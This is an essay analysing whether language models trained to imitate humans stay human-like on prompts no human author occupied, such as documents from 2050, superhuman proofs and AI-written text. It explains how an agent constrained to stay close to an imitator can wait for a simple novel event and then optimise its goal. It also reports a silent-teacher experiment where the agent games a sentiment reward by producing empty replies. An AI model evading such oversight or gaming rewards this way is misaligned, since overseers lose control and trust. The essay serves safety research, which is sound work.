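# Conditioning a human imitator on contexts no human author ever occupied

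## Human imitators, prompts and the ceiling argument

A human imitator is a model trained only to predict what humans would write or do next in a given context. The large language models behind today's chatbots begin as roughly this kind of imitator, since they learn to continue text, most of it written by people, before they are trained to answer questions or follow instructions. Some researchers find this reassuring because they think a model that does what a human would do should be about as safe and capable as a human. But a user can ask such a model to continue a document dated 2050, or a proof by a mathematician better than any who has lived. No human has ever written from either position, so it is unclear how far the researchers' reasoning applies to these prompts.

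### Prediction as imitation

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the phrase "Thank you for your" appears a thousand times in a collection of text, followed by "support" 300 times, "patience" 150 times and other words the remaining 550 times. A model that has learned this collection well gives "support" a probability of 0.30 and "patience" 0.15. To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The context is everything the model is given before it continues, including the prompt and the model's own earlier output.

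*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) gives the counting rule in general form. For a string of *k* tokens, the frequency of each possible next token in the training text is

$$p(x_{k+1}\mid x_{1:k})=\frac{\text{count}(x_{1:k+1})}{\text{count}(x_{1:k})}$$

Training adjusts the model's weights, without counting anything, to lower the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the example, this penalty is about 1.9 when "patience" comes next and 3.0 when "service" does. The average over the thousand cases is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. The counting rule gives no probabilities for a string that never occurs in the collection, because both counts are zero. Most prompts longer than a sentence or two never occur there, so the model nearly always has to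 generalise from similar text.

Robotics researchers know the same procedure as behavioural cloning. They record what a demonstrator (a human whose behaviour the model is to copy) does in each situation, and fit a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, to the recordings. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of this method, and cites work by Pomerleau from 1988 for the wider field of imitation learning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) writes out the equivalence. Behavioural cloning with a logarithmic penalty selects the policy

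$$\hat{\pi}=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log \pi(a_h^i\mid z^i,a_{1:h-1}^i)$$

where $z^i$ is the starting context of the *i*-th recording and $a_h^i$ is the demonstrator's *h*-th action after it. Read "token" for "action" and this is the objective on which developers train language models. The main difference lies in the demonstrators, who in the case of a language model number in the millions and mostly never knew that they were demonstrating anything.

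An accurate imitator also reproduces mistakes. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) includes part of a transcript from a word-recognition experiment in which the participant had to press E for a real English word and R for an invented one. The participant correctly pressed R for "bunkpunk" and E for "bloodshed", but wrongly pressed R for "seaplane". A model that ruled out that last answer would be better at recognizing English words than this participant, but worse at imitating them.

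### What a prompt does

After "All our operators are busy. Thank you for your", the next word is much more likely to be "patience" than "support". If the first sentence is "You flew forty missions" instead, "service" becomes more likely. A good predictor uses the earlier words as evidence about who is writing, to whom and in what kind of document, even though neither sentence names a phone company or a veteran. Conditioning means choosing the context, by a prompt or otherwise, so that the model samples from its predictions of what comes next.

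*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares training data to the output of a camera. Events in the world lead people to write things, some of the writing reaches the internet, and developers scrape and filter it. Prompting a model then means supposing that the camera recorded a particular string. The model infers which states of the world would most likely have produced the string, and predicts the next token from those states. The paper calls this supposition an observation conditional, because it concerns what the camera would record, not whether the text is true. For example, writing "New York Times" at the top of a prompt conditions on a text with those words at the top, which could come from the newspaper but also from a student or a forger.

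This is a hypothesis about how language models work internally, and Hubinger and colleagues list several alternatives, including that a model is a loose collection of rules of thumb. Describing the writer also doesn't always help as much as the hypothesis might suggest. When Binz and colleagues put facts about a participant, such as age, nationality and education, before an experiment's transcript, the models' predictions of that participant's choices barely changed. The effects ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 in Cohen's *d*, which measures differences in standard deviations; an effect of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. Earlier studies had found that such descriptions can align a model's answers with those of whole populations. A prompt may therefore be better at specifying a group of writers than an individual within it.

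### The ceiling argument

The ceiling argument is that an accurate imitator of humans does nothing that humans would not do, and so is about as safe and as capable as they are. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the safety claim, at least as it applies to human extinction.

Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few of those who might would then accept human extinction. A model that seized control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of anyone, and easy to tell from a human. An advanced imitator is likely to imitate well, because its training is aimed entirely at making it hard to distinguish from a person. On this view, the optimisation target is itself safe. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how an advanced imitator could make such a large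 prediction error, and Cohen and Hutter ask for care at every step of that explanation.

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator that develops aims of its own. One instead involves the context. In this scenario, which they draw from a 2022 story by the writer Gwern Branwen, the imitator comes to treat its own recent output as the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues the story until the AI takes over. Cohen and Hutter reply that this is unlikely unless someone deliberately opens the prompt with such a story. If someone does, the imitator continues it as a human author would, and a human author does not know how to take over the world. The author can describe the conquest in outline, but the words would accomplish nothing even if a computer carried out the character's actions on the internet as they were written.

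That seems right for science fiction, since people write a lot of it. The reply is weaker if the model treats the text as something other than a story written by a human.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) prove a theorem related to the ceiling argument in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They study an imitator that learns as it acts and can ask the demonstrator what to do. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted the whole time, its probability under the imitator has an upper bound, and that the imitator's questions quickly become rare. The bound applies to any dangerous event that would have been unlikely under the demonstrator. The theorem compares the imitator with a demonstrator who could have acted in its place.

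Steven Byrnes (2026) defends the part about capability in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He is very pessimistic about advanced AI in general, so his agreement about imitators carries some weight. He holds that imitators are not ruthless by default, because the people they imitate are not. He argues that the same dependence on people keeps them from working things out far beyond the human data, so he expects superintelligence to come from systems that search for whatever actions achieve a goal.

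Cole Wyeth, in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, is more hopeful. A faithful model of a person contains that person's values, and faster hardware could run it at many times human speed, making it in effect a superhuman researcher. So any ceiling would limit what the model does in a given situation, but not how fast it works. Wyeth says the argument requires the model to keep acting as the person would in new circumstances and over long runs, which he considers hard to achieve.

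### Human precedent

A context has human precedent if real people have written or acted in situations relevantly like it, and is unprecedented otherwise. New wording alone is not enough for "new circumstances", since nearly every prompt is a string of words absent from the training text. For example, a complaint to a phone company founded last week may match nothing in that text, but many people have written complaints to phone companies.

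The word "relevantly" leaves room for dispute, and precedent comes in degrees. Few people have kept a diary through an Antarctic winter, but the model has something to go on. Nobody has kept one on Mars. Three unprecedented contexts raise the problem most sharply:

- **Documents from the future.** Everything in the training text dates from before the training. Hubinger and colleagues treat the date of a document as a hidden fact that the model has to estimate, and consider it unclear whether a model that has seen only past dates can generalise to later ones.
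- **Work by superhuman experts.** A prompt can credit a proof or a chess game to someone better than any human on record. The model has seen the work of strong humans and weaker ones, and has to extend the pattern past its end.
- **Text by an AI.** The training data may well contain such text, because people have been posting the output of language models for years. It still lacks human precedent: to predict it accurately is to predict a machine. Many of the dangers that Hubinger and colleagues see in conditioning arise when a model predicts another AI system, perhaps without its users noticing.

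Human writing also contains imitations of all three, such as novels set in 2050 and stories told by robots, so a model may treat the prompt as fiction and continue it as a novelist would. People who write these prompts usually want something other than fiction. Hubinger and colleagues want to use predictive models for tasks slightly beyond human ability, for instance by having a model predict the outcome of a long research project that no one has carried out. A context in which people have already done the work is of little use for that purpose.

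### Base models and the systems people use

The ceiling argument applies to imitators, and the assistants that people talk to are no longer pure imitators. A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on text and not trained further. Post-training then uses examples or reinforcement learning to turn it into an assistant or an agent. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, receives a score and becomes more likely to produce outputs that score well, whether or not a human would have written them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current leading language models as reinforcement learners with a penalty for straying from a purely predictive base model. The penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Cohen and Hutter claim safety only for imitation,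 and warn against agents that developers train for competence and set to plan over the long term.

Binz and colleagues measured how far post-training moves a model from human behaviour. Their dataset, Psych-201, holds transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. For each response, they compared the probability that a post-trained Qwen, Llama or Olmo model gave to what the person did with the probability its base model gave. The base model predicted people better in almost every pairing. The base models' average advantage was *d* = 0.11 over models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 over models trained to reason. These effects are small, but they have grown in the Qwen family. For instruction-following models, the gap rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving as predictors of people.

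Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models guess the most common human answer less accurately than they did before post-training, so the problem is not just that they give that answer too often. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. For reasoning, the researchers suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the biases and shortcuts that shape human judgement. But further training can also improve predictions of people: Centaur, which was trained further on human choices from such experiments, predicted people better than before, even on tasks outside its training set (*d* = 0.28).

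Post-training also seems to move a model's prose away from human text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gives base and post-trained versions of a model the same opening of a document and checks how much of each continuation appears word for word in a large reference corpus. It reports this shift but cautions that such overlap is only a proxy.

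None of this shows that language models have lost what they learned from humans. Byrnes thinks that they still owe their abilities almost entirely to pretraining, although a reader commenting on his post objected that reinforcement learning plays a growing part. The AI company Anthropic says that human-like behaviour appears to be the default in its assistants and that it would not know how to train an assistant without it. *The Persona Selection Model*, by three of its researchers (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Joe Carlsmith, who also works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself in a talk of December 2025, likewise expects pretraining to leave human concepts available to a model. He still finds it plausible that any such system will behave strangely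 on some inputs unlike those in its training, but adds that this does not imply dangerous behaviour where it matters.

If the account of Marks and colleagues is right, a post-trained model is still conditioned on a context that no human author occupied, because the Assistant is an AI and the people who wrote the training text had at most imagined being one. A user who asks a chatbot an everyday question is then like a researcher who prompts a base model for a paper from 2050, in that both want text from a position that no person has held. This raises the question of what keeps the model's behaviour human in such contexts.

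## Why the human bound does not reach unprecedented contexts

Training moves a language model towards human behaviour only on average, over contexts that people have produced. The ceiling argument depends on the stronger claim that the model stays close to humans in whichever context a user chooses.

### What training controls

Write $h(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a human continues the context $x$ with the token $y$, and $m(y\mid x)$ for the model's probability. In that context, the KL divergence from human to model is

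$$\mathrm{KL}_x(h\,\|\,m)=\sum_y h(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{h(y\mid x)}{m(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and large when the model gives little probability to something people often do. The penalty that training minimises, the average of −log *p*, equals this divergence averaged over contexts, plus a term for the randomness of human writing that no model can remove. Training therefore lowers the average

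$$\bar D=\sum_x q(x)\,\mathrm{KL}_x(h\,\|\,m)$$

where $q(x)$ is the frequency of the context $x$ in human text. Most long strings are unique, so it is easier to think of $x$ as a kind of context, such as complaint letters or Antarctic diaries, and of $\mathrm{KL}_x$ as the average within that kind.

No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. It follows that

$$\mathrm{KL}_x(h\,\|\,m)\le\frac{\bar D}{q(x)}$$

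Suppose the average divergence is 0.01 nats per token, which would make the model a very accurate imitator. The divergence is then at most 0.02 nats for a kind of context that makes up half of all text, but the bound rises to 0.01 / 0.000001 = 10,000 nats for a kind that makes up one millionth of it.

A limit of 10,000 nats is no constraint. Even a model that picks every token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 diverges from any human by at most ln 32,000, or about 10.4 nats. An average divergence of 0.01 nats would therefore allow random output in any kind of context rarer than about one in a thousand.

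If the average divergence is at most 0.01 nats, contexts where it exceeds 1 nat can make up at most 1% of human text, since a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.01. Large divergences are therefore rare for prompts that resemble a random sample of human writing. This guarantee doesn't extend to a request for a paper from 2050, because the user chose that context for being unlike anything in the sample.

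Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make a related point about whole responses. KL divergence is the mean of a log-ratio between two probabilities, and a mean can hide extreme values. In a graph-reasoning task, they tracked the divergence during training, along with the share of responses in the data whose probability the model underestimated by some large factor. The divergence fell steadily, but that share could rise. The divergence over a whole response also grew in proportion to its length, so 0.01 nats per token can amount to 10 nats over a thousand tokens. They also prove that next-token training limits severe underestimates better than the average divergence alone would suggest, but this result is about responses drawn from the training distribution.

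The order of the two distributions also matters. KL(human || model) heavily penalises a model that neglects things people do, but barely penalises one that adds things people don't do. If a model imitates humans perfectly 99% of the time and spends the other 1% on something no human would ever do, its KL(human || model) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, while its KL(model || human) is infinite. The ceiling argument is about that 1%, which training barely penalises.

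### Contexts with no human distribution

If humans never produce a context $x$, the probability $h(y\mid x)$ is undefined, which is a more serious problem than a loose bound. It is the probability that humans write $x$ followed by $y$, divided by the probability that they write $x$, and here both are zero. The counting rule also gives 0/0 for any string missing from the training text, but a larger sample can often help in that case. No sample collected before 2050, however large, could contain a genuine news article from 2050.

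The user of such a prompt wants the continuation of a real article, which human records do not contain. The text usually does have some human continuation, but it is the one a novelist would write.

What a human would write in a context no human has occupied depends on a model of how people would behave there. For example, what a mathematician better than any who has lived would write next depends on which human traits stay fixed as ability increases. Two models of human behaviour can make the same predictions about every page ever written and different predictions about this mathematician's next page. No training example favours either model, so which one the imitator follows depends on which patterns the network learns most readily.

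In their argument for safety, Cohen and Hutter claim that very few people who gained total control over humanity would accept human extinction. If no human has ever gained such control, nobody has recorded what a person does with it. The claim comes instead from a general understanding of people. It is a good guess about humans, and an advanced imitator may well make it too, but the imitator's training would never have tested it.

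Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's theorem avoids this difficulty because their imitator can query the demonstrator about what to do, but no demonstrator is available for a document from 2050.

### Staying close to an imitator

Small errors in an imitator can matter a great deal when developers use it to keep a reinforcement learning agent human-like. Cohen and colleagues analysed this arrangement, in which a limit on KL(agent || imitator) keeps the agent close to the imitator.

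The limit would work well if developers could measure the agent's divergence from the trusted human directly. If the human never takes an action, any chance of the agent taking it makes the divergence infinite, so no finite limit allows the action. Cohen and colleagues show that limiting another common measure, total variation distance, works much worse. Under that limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even when developers compare the agent with a perfect copy of the human.

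In practice, developers compare the agent with an imitator. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so an agent can be fairly close to an imitator that is close to the human and still be far from the human. Suppose a human never takes some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because nothing in the data rules it out. The human's divergence from the imitator is about 0.01 nats. An agent that always takes the action has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the human.

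Their Theorem 1, titled "Little constraint in novel situations", concerns how much probability an imitator leaves for such actions. The theorem uses an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that might be generating the human's actions. It gives a program of $\ell$ bits an initial weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so that simpler explanations count for more, and then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as the human acts. No computer can run it exactly, but theorists use it as a model of extremely careful prediction.

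Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before, and let $U$ be the goal the agent pursues. Write $K(\cdot)$ for the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something. Let $v$ be any score below the best that the agent could expect to reach without a limit. The theorem states that once $E$ happens, there is a policy $\pi$ that scores above $v$ and whose divergence from the imitator $\xi$, in bits, satisfies

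$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)<K(E)+K(U)+K\big(v\,\xi(x)\big)+d$$

Here $\xi(x)$ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and the constant $d$ is the same for every event and goal. An agent allowed that much divergence can do almost as well as an agent with no limit on divergence.

The proof pairs each program $s$ that predicts the human with a second program $s'$ that runs $s$ until $E$ happens and from then on acts to achieve $U$. The second program needs extra bits to specify the event, the goal and how close to the optimum it should come. If it needs 100 extra bits, its initial weight is $2^{-100}$ times the weight of $s$. The two programs make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so evidence from that period cannot change the ratio. This holds for every $s$, so the modified programs together have at least $2^{-100}$ of the imitator's total weight when $E$ happens.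 The imitator therefore gives the optimising behaviour at least $2^{-100}$ times the probability that the optimiser gives it, and the divergence is at most 100 bits, or about 69 nats.

The agent incurs this penalty only once, however long it goes on optimising. More training data doesn't raise the penalty much either. Data can eliminate programs that predict humans badly, but $s'$ is wrong about humans only after $E$, and all the data come from before $E$. The history affects the bound only through the term $K(v\,\xi(x))$. A suitable choice of $v$ keeps that term to roughly the logarithm of the history's length, so ten times as much text would add only a few bits.

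An agent might still have to wait a long time for an unprecedented event simple enough that changing its behavior afterward requires little divergence from the imitator. The wait does not get much harder over time, however, because the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, as Cohen and colleagues prove in Proposition 2. Every moment is a new event, since the clock has never shown that time before, and some times have very short descriptions. For example, the start of 2050 is simpler to specify than a random second in 2043. If its goal is not urgent, an agent can imitate the human until a simple unprecedented event occurs, using none of its allowed divergence, and then use all of it.

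The bound is less alarming when the goal is complicated. A reward that a large neural network computes could take millions of bits to specify, and then the theorem would allow the limit to work. But the agent doesn't have to specify the reward exactly if some simple behaviour scores well on it.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues found such a behaviour in an experiment with Mixtral, a base model from Mistral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations of 256 tokens each. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the imitator that the agent had to stay close to. A small classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and that score was the agent's reward.

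Developers usually penalize the agent in proportion to its divergence. The researchers had trouble with this method because the agent either ignored the penalty once it found a rewarding strategy or, under a higher penalty, never learned anything. They instead set a strict limit on the agent's total divergence over the conversation. They used a limit of 20 nats in three runs and 10 nats in four, but discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.

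An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student's replies were empty too. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or ensure that every reply was empty, but it used almost all of that budget to move the conversation towards silence.

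Most of the divergence came from the first few replies. After several rounds of silence, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence. The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations without raising the total budget, which halved the divergence available per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent under the 10-nat budget and became more frequent under the 20-nat budget. Low divergence per token is therefore a poor indicator of how human-like a long conversation will be.

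For each pair of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, chose which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable. The table shows how often it chose each side.

| Pair | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20-nat agent / Mixtral | 11.3% / 88.7% | 4.0% / 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent / Mixtral | 15.3% / 84.7% | 29.0% / 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent / 10-nat agent | 17.7% / 82.3% | 14.3% / 85.7% |

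More optimisation made the teacher both worse and simpler. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent's divergence from the human data probably exceeded 10 nats, even though its divergence from Mixtral did not. Ten nats correspond to a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training would show a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who remarks, for instance, that they didn't want to be a bother. Their conclusion is a plausible guess, but nobody could measure the divergence from the human data.

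The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an optimiser can easily steer an imitator into a simple pattern that humans would rarely follow. That pattern was silence, which is simple for reasons unrelated to this particular reward, so the experiment does not show that the best way to earn a reward is usually simple. It also did not test novel contexts, since conversations between teachers and students have plenty of human precedent. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

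They propose to fix this by keeping the agent close to a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human gives it. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, instead change the agent's beliefs about reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent thinks a very large negative reward is also possible. After a long run of high rewards, it becomes wary of novel schemes because it has a lot to lose.

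### Sampling and searching

Theorem 1 applies to an optimiser that developers keep close to an imitator. It does not cover someone who prompts a base model and reads the output. In that case, if the modified programs need 100 extra bits, the proof implies only that the idealised imitator starts optimising with probability at least $2^{-100}$. The real probability could be higher, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

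Cohen and Hutter discuss plain imitation in reply to the researcher David Krueger, who argues that "achieve X" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would". If people happened to act optimally in some context, an imitator might learn the simpler rule and apply it in similar contexts. Cohen and Hutter answer that an imitator has to explain all of its data, and that a model in which people act like people in most contexts and like perfect optimisers in a few special ones would be cumbersome. They add that even very careful human work is easy to distinguish from that of an optimiser that takes over the world to be sure of success.

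The program $s'$ in the proof of Theorem 1 is a cumbersome model of this sort. A sampler will almost never draw from it, which fits their reply to Krueger. But an optimiser can find it because it scores well, and the low probability of sampling it then offers little protection.

Someone who searches for effective prompts falls between these cases, although the theorem does not cover them and the comparison is an inference. If a user keeps one prompt, draws $N$ replies and picks the best, any given reply becomes at most $N$ times as likely as before, so the selection adds at most $\ln N$ nats of divergence. Picking the best of 10 replies adds at most 2.3 nats. To reach the 10-nat agent's limit, the user would need about 22,000 replies, which is too many to read but easy for software to score. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that success at picking the best of many replies strongly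 predicts success after reinforcement learning, which suggests that both methods use the same unlikely outputs.

Changing the prompt gives the user more freedom. The user samples normally from each prompt, so the divergence from the base model given that prompt is zero, and no budget limits how strange the prompt can be. If each token in a 50-token prompt has a probability of 1 in 150, the whole prompt has a negative log-probability of about 250 nats. The teacher agent could never have written it within its divergence budget, but a user can type it without using any of that budget.

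However, most people try no more than a few dozen prompts, notice when a reply is strange, and judge answers by much more than sentiment. The comparison with an optimiser therefore seems weak for someone trying out different phrasings, but much stronger for software that tests thousands of prompts against an automatic score. If the score has a flaw, the software will tend to find prompts that exploit it, and it is likely to find them in unprecedented contexts, where human data rule out so little.

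### Whether good generalisation is enough

The averaging argument shows what training permits, but trained models may do much better than that. A model could produce random text in rare contexts without much effect on its average, but language models routinely give sensible continuations of prompts that never occurred in their training text. A model uses the same weights for common and rare contexts, so one that has learned how people write diaries, and how they write about cold and isolation, may need few examples of diaries from Antarctica. If it has learned something like a general model of people, it might also write a believable diary from Mars.

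*LongTail-Swap* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models handle rare words, gives some evidence of both the strength and the limits of this kind of generalisation. It reports that accuracy falls sharply from the most frequent words to the rarest, but stays well above the 50% that guessing would give, even for words that occur only once in the training text. The models may infer a new word's meaning from its pieces, or learn it from a single example.

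LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, directly measured errors in the probabilities that language models assign to sentences. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as a language in which they could calculate the exact probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences from that language and tested them on others.

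The new models gave too little probability to sentences they had not seen, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sentences. Training on up to 30 million sentences reduced the shortfall, but the improvement levelled off. The models also gave too much probability to sentences that the researchers had scrambled by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. So probability had moved from sentences the language's "speaker" would say to sentences it would hardly ever say. These models were tiny by current standards, and a rare sentence is much less of a challenge than an unprecedented context, so the size of the effect may not carry over to today's models.

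An extension of this method could test the reply from generalisation more directly. Researchers could build an artificial language in which texts change with their date, withhold every text after a certain date and measure how well a model predicts the missing ones. There would be a right answer to compare the predictions with, because the researchers would have the program that generates the texts. But success would show only that the model can extrapolate an artificial speaker's habits, and people's habits may be harder to extrapolate.

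Tests with real people can cover situations that are new to the model, and Centaur's success on psychological tasks outside its training set is encouraging. Researchers could check Centaur's predictions because those tasks had human participants, but they can't check predictions about an author from 2050.

Comparing several models trained on the same text may be more useful for such contexts. Where the models disagree, the text does not determine what a human would do. In *LongTail-Swap*, the gap between the best and worst models was up to 3.8 times as wide for the rarest words as for the most frequent, so differences between models seem to matter more where examples are scarce. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because models with similar designs might all extrapolate in the same inhuman way.

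## How the model settles on an author for a strange prompt

Human data often doesn't determine how an unprecedented prompt should continue, but the model must still continue it. In one common account, the model treats the prompt as evidence about where the text came from. A page that claims to solve a famous problem might come from an honest but mistaken amateur, a parodist, an exceptional mathematician, an AI, or someone testing a language model. Each would continue the page differently, and the model's prediction is an average of their continuations, weighted by how likely each author is.

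### Weighing the explanations

Write $e$ for an explanation of the context $x$. The probability of the next token $y$ is then

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_e p(y\mid x,e)\,p(e\mid x),\qquad p(e\mid x)\propto p(e)\,p(x\mid e)$$

Here $p(e)$ is how likely explanation $e$ is before the model reads the prompt $x$, and $p(x\mid e)$ is how likely a source of that kind would be to produce $x$. Their product is the explanation's weight, and $p(e\mid x)$ is that weight divided by the total across all explanations.

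*Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) describes a program that explicitly does something similar. It keeps a separate model of players at each skill level and adds up the surprisal, −log *p*, that each model assigns to the moves so far. It then predicts the player's next moves with whichever model has the lowest total. A true mixture would keep every model and give more weight to those with lower totals.

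Suppose a page claims a full solution to a famous problem. The weights in this table are invented.

| Explanation | Weight | Share at first | Share if the solution is correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed honest attempt | 10⁻⁴ | 90.9% | 0% |
| Parody | 10⁻⁵ | 9.1% | 0% |
| AI author | 10⁻⁸ | 0.009% | 90.9% |
| Human success | 10⁻⁹ | 0.0009% | 9.1% |

At first the page is almost certainly a failed attempt. Evidence that the solution is correct rules out failures and parodies, so the probability that an AI wrote the page rises to about 91%. The evidence doesn't favour AIs over humans, because the odds of AI to human stay at ten to one throughout.

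The ratio depends on what the model knows about the world. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a prompt that presents an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the players were most likely exceptional humans. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a computer. A model trained on old text can therefore predict a human author for the same prompt that leads a model trained on newer text to predict an AI. This matters because a predicted AI may be dangerous to consult.

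The 91% also depends on which explanations are included. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model might instead predict that the whole field is further along than it really is, which would make a human solution more likely. If that raised the weight of a human success from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, the AI's share would fall to about 9%.

### Claims and facts

The table assumes evidence that the solution is correct, which a user can rarely supply, because someone who already had a correct solution would not need to ask for one. The user can instead type a claim, such as a line stating that three experts have checked the proof.

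Suppose such a line appears on half of all correct solutions, one in ten parodies and one in a thousand failed attempts. Adding it to the prompt raises parody's share from 9% to 90%, but the AI's share only to about 0.5%. The line was meant to make the page more credible, but parodists can write it as easily as experts can.

In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an observation conditional lets a user ask what happens if a camera shows a diamond in a vault, but not what happens if the diamond is really there, because someone could have put a picture in front of the lens. What the model infers from an observation also depends on what other information it has. Given a report that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, it might infer that he went home to his family. If it also had the information that he grew up there, it might instead infer that there had been an earthquake.

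In early 2023, Hubinger and colleagues reported two samples from a GPT-3.5 model that show how much a title can matter. When they gave it the prompt "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", which is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, the model replied that there was unfortunately no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution and began to outline it.

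The change fits the mixture account, since a research organisation is less likely than an essayist to use that title for a paper without a solution. However, the researchers had only one sample for each prompt, and the model was post-trained. The supposed solution was also very vague, at least in its introduction. Hubinger and colleagues say that they got an article that claimed to solve the problem, but could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt.

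### Taking the prompt for fiction or for a prompt

A title such as "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could belong to a serious book or an April Fools' joke. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding observations that a joke would be unlikely to produce, such as the page still being there on other days, coverage in reliable newspapers, and cryptographically signed endorsements from researchers. Developers could also label each training document with its date and web address, so that users could specify a reliable source. The label would still be an observation that someone could have forged. Contradictions within the prompt can also mislead the model about the source. If a video subtly breaks the laws of physics, the model might conclude that it comes from an animated film.

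Adding more observations creates another problem, because together they can become so unlikely that the best explanation is a person typing them into a language model. The training data may well contain examples of this. Suppose the table had a fifth row for a tester's prompt, with a weight of 10⁻⁷. Given the page alone, the tester's share would be under 0.1%. Now add endorsements so impressive that they would accompany half of the correct solutions and half of the testers' prompts, but only one parody in ten thousand and one failed attempt in a million. The tester's share rises to 88%, and the AI's is about 9%.

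A model that settles on this explanation may continue with whatever a longer prompt would have contained and never reach the solution. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that users can reliably disguise their prompts as real observations, because some facts, such as the factors of a very large number, are far easier to check than to produce, and a forger would have to leave them out. They have more hope for a model that recognises a prompt but still predicts what would follow if its contents were genuine. They consider this plausible and expect developers to work on it anyway, since a model that only extends people's questions is not much use.

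### Evidence that models infer authors

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea in a simple artificial setting. He generated 10,000 encyclopedia articles, each with ten statements by one author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both, even though the sets contradicted each other. A network then learned to predict the articles without any labels for their authors. From its internal state at the fifth token, a simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one of the consistent types, it wrote as that type 89% of the time.

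Prompts often look unlike any document in the training text. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) studied whether the inference still works on such prompts. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. They generated training documents from five hidden rules and made each prompt by joining separate examples from one rule, with abrupt jumps that would be unlikely within a training document. They proved that an ideal predictor still converges on the right rule as examples accumulate, provided each example reveals more about the rule than the jumps obscure. In experiments, networks became more accurate with more examples and with longer ones.

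The networks failed on prompts generated by rules outside the five. A mixture can only shift weight between explanations the model already has, so a prompt by an unprecedented author is harder to handle than an oddly formatted one. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might reach some new explanations by recombining parts of familiar ones, such as known content with a known grammatical pattern. The model would presumably have to do something similar to imitate a mathematician better than any who has lived.

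Chess allows a test on real human data because ratings measure each author's skill. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a network to predict the next character in records of 16 million online games, without giving it the players' ratings. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal state distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the same method on an untrained network.

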